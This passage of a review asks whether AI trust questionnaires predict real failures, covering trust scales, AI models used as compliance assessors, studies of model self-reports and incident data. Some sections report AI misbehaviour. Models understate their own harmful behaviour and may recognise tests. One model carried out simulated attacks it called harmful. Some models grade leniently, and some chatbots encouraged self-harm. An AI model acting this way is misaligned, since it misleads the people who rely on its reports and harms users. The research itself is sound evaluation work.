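The Trust in Automation Scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) has 12 items that users rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and her co-authors wrote the items for automated machines in general, and AI researchers often just replace "the system" with "the AI".

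When Scharowski and Brühlmann tested the scale on AI, each participant watched one trustworthy and one untrustworthy system on video. One was a self-driving car and the other a chatbot. The untrustworthy car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the untrustworthy chatbot claimed that the sky was brown. The average ratings were:

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
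| Chatbot gives wrong answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

People's ratings therefore respond strongly to failures they can easily see, such as calling the sky brown. But each shopper on the Norwegian company's website sees only their own recommendations, so few would notice if the recommender treated older shoppers worse.

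Jian and her co-authors treated trust and distrust as opposites because they found an almost perfect negative correlation between them, about −0.95. In the AI study, the correlation was −0.70. A common measure of how well a statistical model fits the answers should be at least 0.95. It was 0.952 for a model that treated trust and distrust as two separate qualities, and 0.887 for a model that treated them as one. The two-quality model still missed the target on another measure of fit.

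The difference matters when someone calculates a score. A person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references might average 6 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items. A newcomer with no firm opinion might average 3.5 and 2.5. To get an overall score, researchers reverse the negative items, so that a 6 becomes a 2 and a 2.5 becomes a 5.5:

- the experienced user: (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.3
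- the newcomer: (7 × 3.5 + 5 × 5.5) / 12 = 4.3

The experienced user, who knows when to check the chatbot's work, gets the same overall score as the newcomer, who doesn't. Scharowski and Brühlmann therefore advise against calculating an overall score. They acknowledge that their result might instead arise because all the distrust items are negatively worded and people tend to misread or skip over negative statements. Even so, reporting separate averages for trust and distrust takes no extra work and loses no information.

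### A three-item version

Twelve items are too many to answer every few minutes while working with an AI. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), Australian researchers tested the full scale on two samples of 270 people, then cut it to three items about whether users feel confident in the assistant, find it reliable and can trust it. They tested the short version on two more samples, of 182 and 180 people.

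Participants read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. In two of the four studies, some participants read about a system that performed well and others about one that performed badly. In the other two, the researchers varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it acted fairly and in the user's interests. People gave the better system significantly higher trust scores every time, on both the full and the short scale. Scores on the short scale also differed with integrity, even though none of its three items mentions it.

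All three items come from the positive half of the original scale, so the short version measures trust but not distrust. The researchers also found two factors in the full scale, but they considered an overall score acceptable because answers to the 12 items were highly consistent. This consistency is only limited support for an overall score, since answers about two closely related qualities can also be consistent.

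The trust scores predicted whether people intended to rely on the AI. In the first two samples, statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions. In the third, the short scale predicted intentions nearly as well as the full one.

However, each participant rated their trust and intentions in the same short survey. Someone who has just agreed that they can trust an assistant will probably also agree that they "would follow the system's recommendation", because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. The researchers note that people don't always act on their intentions, and call for studies that measure how people behave.

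Users' intention to rely on a system is a measure of their trust, not of the system's failures. Higher trust can even lead to more harm. Suppose 1,000 people consult a medical app, and it gives 10% of them wrong advice. If 400 people follow the app's advice, about 40 will act on wrong advice. If a friendlier design raises the app's trust score and 800 people follow its advice, about 80 will, even though the error rate hasn't changed.

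### How a user's judgement goes wrong

Schlicker and colleagues explain in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model how people come to trust a bad system or distrust a good one. People can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, such as a published error rate, the look of the screen or a colleague's opinion. The judgement is accurate only if four conditions hold:

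- **Relevance:** the cue is related to the quality the person cares about.
- **Availability:** the person has access to the cue.
- **Detection:** the person notices it.
- **Utilisation:** the person interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

An app that checks photos of moles for melanoma might be right 95% of the time on lighter skin and 80% on darker skin. Alice and Bob both have darker skin and want an app that is right at least 90% of the time, so by their own standard they shouldn't trust it.

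The developer has published the results for each skin colour, but behind a link that is easy to miss. Alice finds the link, sees the 80% and decides not to rely on the app. Bob misses it and asks a colleague with lighter skin, who says the app has always been right. She is honest, but her experience is weak evidence of how well the app will work for Bob. If both filled in a trust scale, Alice might average 2 and Bob 6, although they judged the same app by the same standard.

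Bob could still misjudge the app even if he found the link. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences influenced people more than the results of large-scale tests. If Bob tried the app on three moles and it was right each time, he might discount the published figure. But an app that is right 80% of the time gets three in a row right about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

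Surveying more users wouldn't solve the problem. If the developer had never tested the app on darker skin, users would lack the most relevant cue, and 10,000 of them could all be wrong. Users also influence one another, so a hundred high ratings may all stem from one enthusiastic review. Official labels and high self-assessment scores are cues too, and if they are misleading, users will repeat the mistake in their own ratings.

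The model is theoretical, and its definition of actual trustworthiness is poorly suited to counting failures. Schlicker and colleagues define it by how well a system meets a person's own standards, so the system becomes more trustworthy if the person lowers them. An expert can reasonably demand more from a diagnostic tool than a novice who has no better alternative. But the app misses the same number of melanomas whatever Bob expects of it, so anyone who wants to predict failures needs its error rates.

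Users can still report problems that assessors would never find in a document. Asking "How many wrong answers did you notice last week?" would be more useful for this than asking about confidence, but it would miss every error the user didn't notice.

### AI models as assessors

People use AI models to answer questionnaires in two ways. They may give a model a company's documents and ask it to assess the system described there, as a human assessor would, or they may ask a model how it would behave.

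The best evidence on grading documents comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). They gave ten language models 120 excerpts from technical documentation, each about a high-risk system such as software for credit scoring or hiring. The models rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the system complied with a particular article of the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts had rated each excerpt on the same scale.

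The researchers compared each model with the median expert, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was within one point of the median expert on all but seven excerpts. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The potential savings are large, since by some estimates a compliance assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500.

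The best model agreed with the median of three experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651), but this doesn't show that it outperformed them. The median is steadier than any one expert's ratings, so it is easier to agree with. One of the six experts was also very harsh and another very lenient, and alpha rises to 0.786 without those two. A fairer test would check how well each expert, and each model, agreed with the median of the other experts.

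Some of the models were too generous. o3 mini gave a higher rating than the median expert for 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one for only 1.7%. Telling GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical made it less generous, but its ratings then matched the experts' less well on every other measure. A company could exploit this leniency by trying several models and submitting the most flattering assessment.

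An AI model wrote the excerpts, which describe fictional systems. The researchers' software first decided whether and how each system should break the law, then had the model write the excerpt to match. The experts mostly found the results plausible, but real documents may be harder to grade, because companies leave things out and don't deliberately include violations for an assessor to find. Fictional systems also can't fail, so nobody can check whether those with poor ratings would have caused more harm.

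Models were also more lenient than people in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), a cybersecurity study. Five models and a group of human experts rated the risk in 18 questions, and the models averaged 1.94 while the experts averaged 3.60. The experts may have been too cautious, and only a count of later attacks could settle that. But an insurer that replaced its experts with these models and kept the same thresholds would rate the same customers as much less risky.

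An AI assessor that reads only documents will give a company credit for a policy that nobody follows, whereas a human assessor can visit the office and question the staff.

### Trying out a questionnaire on simulated people

Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025) tested the 253 questions in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* with GPT-4o instead of recruiting professionals. The questions cover whether an AI system and the organisation behind it include and respect different groups of people. GPT-4o invented 70 professionals, such as data scientists and compliance officers of different ages and backgrounds, and commented on their behalf on which questions were relevant to their work, how useful the bank was, and what to change.

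After this trial, the researchers reworded seven questions. The other 246 may already have been clear, or they may have seemed clear to GPT-4o because it had also drafted many of the questions, and a model is unlikely to be confused by its own phrasing. One published question is "Does the AI system respect human rights, diversity, and autonomy of individuals?" Two real assessors could easily disagree about what would justify a yes, or answer yes for one part and no for another.

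A simulated compliance officer also doesn't have to deal with an unresponsive supplier or a missing test report. The SINTEF researchers discovered that ALTAI had no "don't know" option when they needed one. Shams and colleagues present simulation as a cheap way to find problems before a questionnaire reaches real people. It can serve that purpose, as long as real people then try the questionnaire. Shams and colleagues also had to check GPT-4o's work. When they asked it for AI-related jobs, it listed 25, and they cut the list to 14 after finding that several didn't exist.

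### Asking a model about its own conduct

If a model could accurately describe how it behaves, a buyer could learn about its failures by asking it. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' answers with their actual behaviour. They usually report the result as a correlation, and a figure near 0 means the answers barely help predict behaviour.

Early studies gave models personality tests designed for people. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models described their personalities consistently, but these descriptions did not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks. For small and medium-sized models, the match with the patterns found in people was close to chance. One possible explanation was that questions about human personality don't suit language models.

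In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested that explanation with 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits, including caution and wordiness. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of those responses for the same traits.

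The questionnaire easily passed the usual checks of internal consistency, but the models' answers about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For caution the correlation was −0.14, although people rated this trait more consistently than any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than the average model, while people rated it slightly more cautious. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote more words than the others.

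With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are uncertain, and the true correlation for wordiness could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.70. The average is more precise, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.18. Contreras sampled the models' behaviour with only 20 requests, so a larger sample might show a somewhat stronger relationship.

Contreras also had three AI models rate the responses. The tested models' descriptions of how responsive and engaged they were had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. A company that used AI judges to check its model's description of itself could therefore conclude that the description was fairly accurate when people would disagree.

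### Can a model tell when it will misbehave?

Contreras compared models with one another, but a buyer might also want to know in which situations a particular model is most likely to go wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. It covered nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 12 entries.

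One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of a range of exam subjects, and included the model's own prediction of each rate. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions couldn't show where it was most likely to give in.

Blandfort and Pawar then compared the models' predictions about themselves with predictions from other sources:

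| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
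| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved predictions of the model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that such answers reflect how AI assistants behave in general, which models probably learned from text about assistants, rather than how each model itself behaves.

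On the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's claim that it would never do something harmful should therefore not reassure a buyer.

On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the more advanced models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than the smaller ones, although the study could have missed a small improvement. Some advanced models also behaved so consistently in tests of agents that there was little variation to predict. This could be because they are safer or because they recognised the tests.

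Blandfort and Pawar cite several more encouraging studies, which found that models' stated preferences or values predict their behaviour in particular settings. But they point out that these studies didn't compare the results with what anyone could have predicted about AI assistants in general. If a model answers that it would refuse to help build a bomb, and then refuses, its answer may only describe what nearly all assistants do.

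*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asked models a narrower question, whether a particular change to a prompt would change their answer. The models had some skill at this but made simple mistakes. In one example, two models predicted that an edit would make no difference, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622. Training improved their predictions. The researchers could check each prediction by running both prompts, but a buyer who can run both prompts can compare the answers directly and doesn't need the prediction.

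Training a model to describe its general behaviour is harder. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on. But the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it.

A model can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 frequently carried out attacks in simulations even when it said, if asked directly, that the attacks would harm real people.

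A buyer who can't test a model would learn more from tests of similar models than from asking the model about itself. This works best where models behave alike. On one evaluation of whether agents broke a company's policies, other models' behaviour didn't help predict a given model's behaviour (the correlation was −0.09), so a buyer planning to let an agent issue refunds would need to test that agent. The model could still help by listing ways AI agents in general might misuse a refund system, each of which the buyer could then test for.

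## What would show that a score predicts failures?

The failures that follow high and low scores are hard to count because nobody keeps a complete record of AI failures. A careless analysis can also make a good questionnaire look useless or even harmful.

### Designing the study

A convincing study would have five steps:

1. Assessors score many systems before anyone knows how they will perform. An assessor who has already read about a chatbot's failure in the news will probably find weaknesses in its documents.
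2. Researchers write down what will count as a failure.
3. They record each system's exposure, meaning how much people use it.
4. They follow every system for the same period, such as a year, including systems that companies withdraw. If a bank drops a faulty system after three months and the researchers leave it out, the rest will look safer than the whole group was.
5. They test whether the score improves on a prediction based only on the system's sector, size and use.

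Defining failure in advance stops researchers from counting a borderline case only when it suits them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For a shop's chatbot, the question might be "Among customers who ask about refunds, how many get wrong information about their rights in a year?" The researchers would also need a threshold for failure, such as more than one wrong answer in 200.

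### A thousand systems

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 systems for a year and 50 of them fail:

| | Systems | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 300 | 27 | 9% |
| High scorers | 700 | 23 | 3.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

Low scorers fail 2.7 times as often as high scorers. But 91% of low scorers don't fail, and 46% of failures come from high scorers.

This score would help a regulator decide where to look first. If the regulator inspects 300 systems at random, it will reach about 15 of the 50 that will fail. If it inspects the 300 low scorers instead, it will reach 27. An insurer could also use the score to set prices. If a failure costs $100,000 on average, the expected cost is $9,000 for a low scorer and about $3,300 for a high scorer.

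The same score would be a poor reason to ban a system. Banning every low-scoring system would prevent 27 failures but also remove 273 systems that would have worked, about ten for every failure prevented. That might be worthwhile if a failure could kill people, or if good alternatives were easy to find. Companies should still monitor high-scoring systems, since these account for nearly half the failures.

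The share of correct predictions is a bad way to judge such a score. Only 50 of the 1,000 systems fail, so someone who predicts that none will fail is right 95% of the time. Someone who predicts that the low scorers will fail and the high scorers won't is right for only 704 systems, or 70%, but finds more than half of the failures.

A score's usefulness also depends on how common failures are. If failures were ten times rarer and low scorers still failed 2.7 times as often, a regulator would have to inspect about 111 low scorers, instead of 11, to find one that would later fail.

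Rare failures also make small studies nearly worthless. With a base rate of 5%, a study of 40 systems would yield about two failures, and there is a 13% chance that it would yield none. Suppose 12 of the 40 are low scorers, the same proportion as before, and both failures occur among them. This is the best result the questionnaire's supporters could hope for from two failures, but a completely useless score would produce it about 8% of the time:

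(12 / 40) × (11 / 39) = 0.085

Even the study of 1,000 systems has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.6 to 4.7 times as many failures among low scorers. That is enough to conclude that the score is related to failure, but an insurer would want a narrower range before setting prices.

### Does the score add anything?

The 1,000 systems could produce exactly this result even if the questionnaire measured nothing except how heavily people use a system. Suppose that 12% of heavily used systems fail and 2% of lightly used ones, whatever their scores, and that most low scorers are heavily used:

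| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use (12% fail) | 210 systems, about 25 failures | 90 systems, about 11 failures |
| Light use (2% fail) | 90 systems, about 2 failures | 610 systems, about 12 failures |
| All | 300 systems, 27 failures | 700 systems, 23 failures |

The totals are the same as before, but a regulator who already knew how heavily people used each system would learn nothing from the score. To rule this out, researchers have to compare low-scoring and high-scoring systems that are in the same sector and similar in use and size.

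They can't measure everything that might matter, but they can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a formula for this, called the E-value, where RR is the ratio of the two failure rates:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 2.74, the E-value is about 4.9. A hidden factor equally related to low scores and to failure could explain the whole gap only if it made each of them at least 4.9 times as likely. Few factors are that strong, but in the example, use is that strong, so researchers should record it.

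A company's size can leave little for other measures to explain. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes a study of web hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse such as phishing sites. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. That is still about a tenth of the variation that size left unexplained, and a company can improve its security without shrinking its business.

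### Exposure and detection

A study that counts incidents can rank AI systems in the wrong order if some make more decisions than others. Suppose one system has ten incidents in a year and another has three. If the first made 10 million decisions and the second made 1 million, the first had one incident per million decisions and the second had three.

In one real example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. The number of such conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations in which users sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. These are rough estimates, because the researchers applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other companies' chatbots. A study should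 report both the number and the share of failures, because here more conversations went wrong even though the chatbots had become safer per conversation.

Companies that look for failures find more of them. Suppose a careful company's system makes 20 serious errors and its staff find 16, while a careless company's system makes 40 and its staff find 10. The careful company reports more errors, so if it also has the higher questionnaire score, a higher score will seem to predict more failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AI companies' own figures, such as the number of accounts they ban, partly reflect how much they have invested in detection.

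Hidden failures could also make a score seem to predict failures when it doesn't. In the study of 1,000 systems, 677 high scorers appeared to work all year. If 40 of those had failed without anyone noticing, the true failure rate among high scorers would be 63 / 700, or 9%, the same as among low scorers. Researchers can reduce this risk by having the same outside testers check the same number of randomly chosen decisions from every system, instead of relying on each company to report its own failures.

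### Repairs and noise

A score can appear not to predict failures because people acted on it. Suppose the owners of the 300 low-scoring systems see the results and fix the problems in 18 of the 27 systems that would have failed. Only nine of the 300 then fail, or 3%, slightly less than the rate among high scorers. Researchers who looked only at the final figures would conclude that the score predicted nothing, although the fixes it prompted had prevented 18 failures.

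Outside assessors could separate prediction from prevention by scoring every system, then giving a randomly chosen half of the companies their results immediately and the other half theirs a year later. Researchers could check whether low scorers failed more often among the companies still waiting, and compare the two halves to see whether receiving the results prevented failures. The assessors would have to report urgent dangers immediately, because it would be wrong to let a medical system harm patients for the sake of an experiment. The design also works badly for self-assessments, because staff learn about the problems while filling in the form.

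Noise weakens the apparent connection between scores and failures. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between systems instead of chance. Scores are unreliable when they depend on who does the assessment, as they did for the Norwegian company's recommender. Failure counts are unreliable too, because a weak system may get through a year without meeting the situation that would make it fail. If the random errors in the two measures are unrelated, the highest correlation that researchers could expect to observe is:

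√(reliability of the scores × reliability of the failure counts)

If the questionnaire scores and the failure measure have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation between them is at most √0.2, or about 0.45, even if trustworthiness completely determined failure. If the true correlation were 0.6, researchers would see about 0.27.

Averaging several assessors' scores raises the limit. If one assessor's scores have a reliability of 0.4, the average of four independent assessors' scores has a reliability of (4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4), or 0.73, and the limit rises to 0.60. A study with one assessor per system may therefore find a low correlation even if the questionnaire is useful.

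A score can seem to predict failures better than it does if errors in the scores are related to errors in the failure counts. For example, an overconfident company may give itself a high score and then fail to report its incidents, so its high score would go with a clean record. Researchers should therefore get the scores and the failure counts from different people.

### When better protection looks harmful

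Researchers who study cyber attacks have already faced most of these problems. Woods and Böhme's (2021) review of that research, *SoK*, sets out a causal model in which a company's losses depend on factors that can't be observed directly, including its security, the threat it faces and its exposure. Researchers therefore use indicators of security, such as how quickly a company installs updates. A questionnaire score would be a similar indicator of an AI system's trustworthiness.

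Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can link higher security spending, or applying updates, to more successful attacks. To see how this can happen, suppose that good protection halves the risk for both banks and small shops, but that criminals attack banks much more often:

| | Well protected | Poorly protected |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 36 breaches at 180 banks (20%) | 8 breaches at 20 banks (40%) |
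| Shops | 1 breach at 20 shops (5%) | 18 breaches at 180 shops (10%) |
| All | 37 breaches at 200 firms (18.5%) | 26 breaches at 200 firms (13%) |

Overall, well-protected firms suffer more breaches, because most of them are banks. Similarly, hospitals and banks may complete AI questionnaires more thoroughly than film websites do, and their AI systems face harder tasks and more determined attackers. A study that didn't adjust for these differences could find that high scorers fail more often.

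Woods and Böhme found that when researchers account for threat and exposure, security indicators help explain which companies suffer attacks, especially if the study uses several indicators. WIFO's *Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), a summary of a seminar Böhme gave at the Austrian research institute, reports that indicators of exposure explain more of the variation than indicators of preventive security.

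Adjusting for size and sector may not be enough if researchers don't know whether firms took precautions before or after an attack. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, analysed answers from 993 of the 2,020 Israeli firms that responded to a government survey. Each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance that a firm had dealt with an attack in the past year, even after adjusting for firm size, industry and internet use. Many firms had probably bought protection because they had been attacked.

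The researchers then used a government directive from 2017 to identify firms that had probably acted before the attacks. This reversed the result: each extra precaution went with a 4.7-point lower chance of an attack. The new estimate is less precise, with a plausible range from about ten points lower to one point higher. Firms that followed the directive may also have had better technical staff, in which case the precautions explain only part of the reduction.

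The survey also illustrates the detection problem, because it covered any attack that a firm "had to handle", including failed attempts, which firms with good monitoring are more likely to notice. A study of AI questionnaires could avoid the confusion over timing by scoring systems before recording their failures, but it would still need a definition of failure that didn't penalise companies for noticing more problems.

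### What incident databases record and miss

Following 1,000 systems would be expensive, but looking up failures in a public database instead could miss some of them. The AI Incident Database, from which Dorton and Stanley took some of the cases for their questionnaire, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Volunteers submit incidents, mostly from news reports, so a system with no entry may have worked perfectly or may have failed without being reported.

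Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, checked the database against a much better record, California's collision reports for self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and the miles they drive each year, and face penalties if they don't. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and at most 0.20 after allowing for late news reports.

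The two records cover slightly different events. The database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas that a person was supervising, so the records would not have matched even with perfect news coverage. But the comparison is still a strong reason to be cautious about using press reports to measure failure. Self-driving cars get a lot of press attention, and coverage of a faulty benefits system or recommender is probably worse.

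*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries. It found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company that files reports with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. OpenAI has many users and constant press coverage, so this doesn't show that its models are unusually unreliable. If famous companies also have large compliance departments that write excellent questionnaire answers, high scores will correlate with more recorded incidents.

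Some kinds of harm are rarely recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that databases are more likely to include sudden, alarming events that lead to legal action. A child who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never have an incident that anyone could report. A questionnaire could therefore predict this kind of harm well without the incident records showing it.

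One entry can also stand for many failures. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm and found 12 matching entries for 2025. An AI model estimated that these entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all from two entries that summarised wider problems. Counting entries would give each of those two the same weight as an entry about a single person's death.

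Databases show what can go wrong and give a minimum number of failures. They can't supply a failure rate, because they don't list the systems that worked or how much people used each system.

### What reporting systems would have to add

The California rules are a good model because they require companies to report both collisions and miles. To test a questionnaire in the same way, researchers would need:

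- a register of systems in use, including those that never fail
- the version of each system that assessors scored, and the dates of later updates
- a regular measure of exposure, such as the number of decisions
- one definition of failure for all companies
- a record of how someone discovered each failure, to reveal differences in detection

Clear definitions matter because companies exploit vague ones. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) draw lessons from nine safety-critical American industries. They cite research on states that didn't require companies to report breaches of encrypted data. Companies used this exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

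Reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, would help make up for the small number of failures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that held for AI, the 40 systems that had two failures might have as many as 600 near misses, enough for a useful analysis. Researchers would first have to show that systems with more near misses also cause more harm. They would also have to account for differences in detection again, because careful companies notice and report more near misses.

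Companies already have much of the information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can collect detailed data on their own systems, while public databases mostly hold broad descriptions. But companies rarely share what they have. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that an honest account of what went wrong is what a lawyer suing the company would want to find. Wei and Heim therefore suggest considering legal protection for people who report voluntarily, alongside compulsory reporting of serious harm. In a survey they cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

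Such protection doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. American pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than 2 million reports to a confidential system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI companies compete fiercely and already withhold a lot of information about their models, so a voluntary scheme could easily attract few of them.

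Current laws won't supply the missing incident data. The EU and California require reports of only the most serious incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires authorities to publish them. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "safety incident" and prepare the way for federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the details and advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have more experience collecting reports of those. That would be easier but would leave out failures such as a biased recommender or a chatbot's bad medical advice.

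Researchers could make progress sooner by working with organisations that already hold the records. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends using the private audit data of companies that deploy AI as the most direct way to measure how often systems fail, including failures caught before they cause harm. Insurers would also be good partners because they have each customer's answers from before the policy began, some measure of the customer's size, and a list of later claims. Claims leave out harm that customers never noticed or that fell on people who didn't complain, but insurers' records at least include the customers whose systems didn't fail.

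## Have scores for AI systems been compared with failures?

No known study has scored a group of AI systems or their makers with a trustworthiness questionnaire and then counted which ones later failed. The closest evidence comes from medical devices, where researchers have checked whether manufacturers recall AI products less often if the products were tested in a clinic. Other researchers have looked only at systems that had already failed, compared trends across the industry, or asked executives about both their safeguards and their losses.

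### Recalls of medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale and publishes a list of those that use AI. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 of these devices until August 2024. They recorded which ones the manufacturers recalled, and whether each had a clinical performance study, which tests how well a device works in real medical settings:

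| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

This comparison is like a questionnaire with a single process question, whether the device had a study. Unlike most research on AI failures, it also includes devices that caused no trouble. Manufacturers recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. Missing information was almost as bad a sign as a "no", which somewhat supports scoring "don't know" as an unfavourable answer.

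The gap is much smaller after adjusting for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the researchers estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing. The first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 12.7%, and the others are even less certain, so a study might make no difference. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information goes with a higher risk, because the probability of this in their model was at least 80%, a looser standard than in most medical research.

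The adjustment may have removed too much of the association between poor testing and recalls. The researchers were right to adjust for hardware, since manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. But they also adjusted for problems that people reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing leads to faults and faults lead to recalls, adjusting for the faults hides part of poor testing's effect on recalls. Their method is also designed to shrink weak associations towards zero.

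*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis, found a stronger link. It covered 950 devices, 60 of which had been recalled at least once. After adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused most of the recalls, and a clinical test could reveal many such errors. However, both teams started from the FDA's list and studied largely the same devices, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

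Neither team adjusted for how many units of each device were in use. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the earlier study but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. These companies may also sell more units, which gives doctors more chances to notice a fault. Recalls also depend partly on the manufacturer's conduct, because a careful company may recall a device that a careless one would leave in hospitals.

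A device that fails may also be running different software from the version the company tested. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of radiology AI in which 44.9% of devices had received software updates.

These studies are modest evidence that the answer to one specific, checkable question is related to later recalls. They don't show that a total score from dozens of questions about fairness, transparency and accountability would also be related to recalls.

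### A study that self-driving cars would allow

Researchers could run a better test with self-driving cars, because companies have already published self-assessments and reported crashes. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists documents from 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021, according to the insurance publication Carrier Management (2026). Assessors could score the documents with the companies' names removed, then compare the scores with later crashes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

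Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in a paper published by Waymo, point out that the national crash reports don't include the miles driven, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from those reports alone. California does collect mileage for cars that companies are testing, so researchers could start there. But with at most 26 companies, some of which may have driven very little, they could detect only a strong relationship between scores and crashes.

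### 480 failures and no successes

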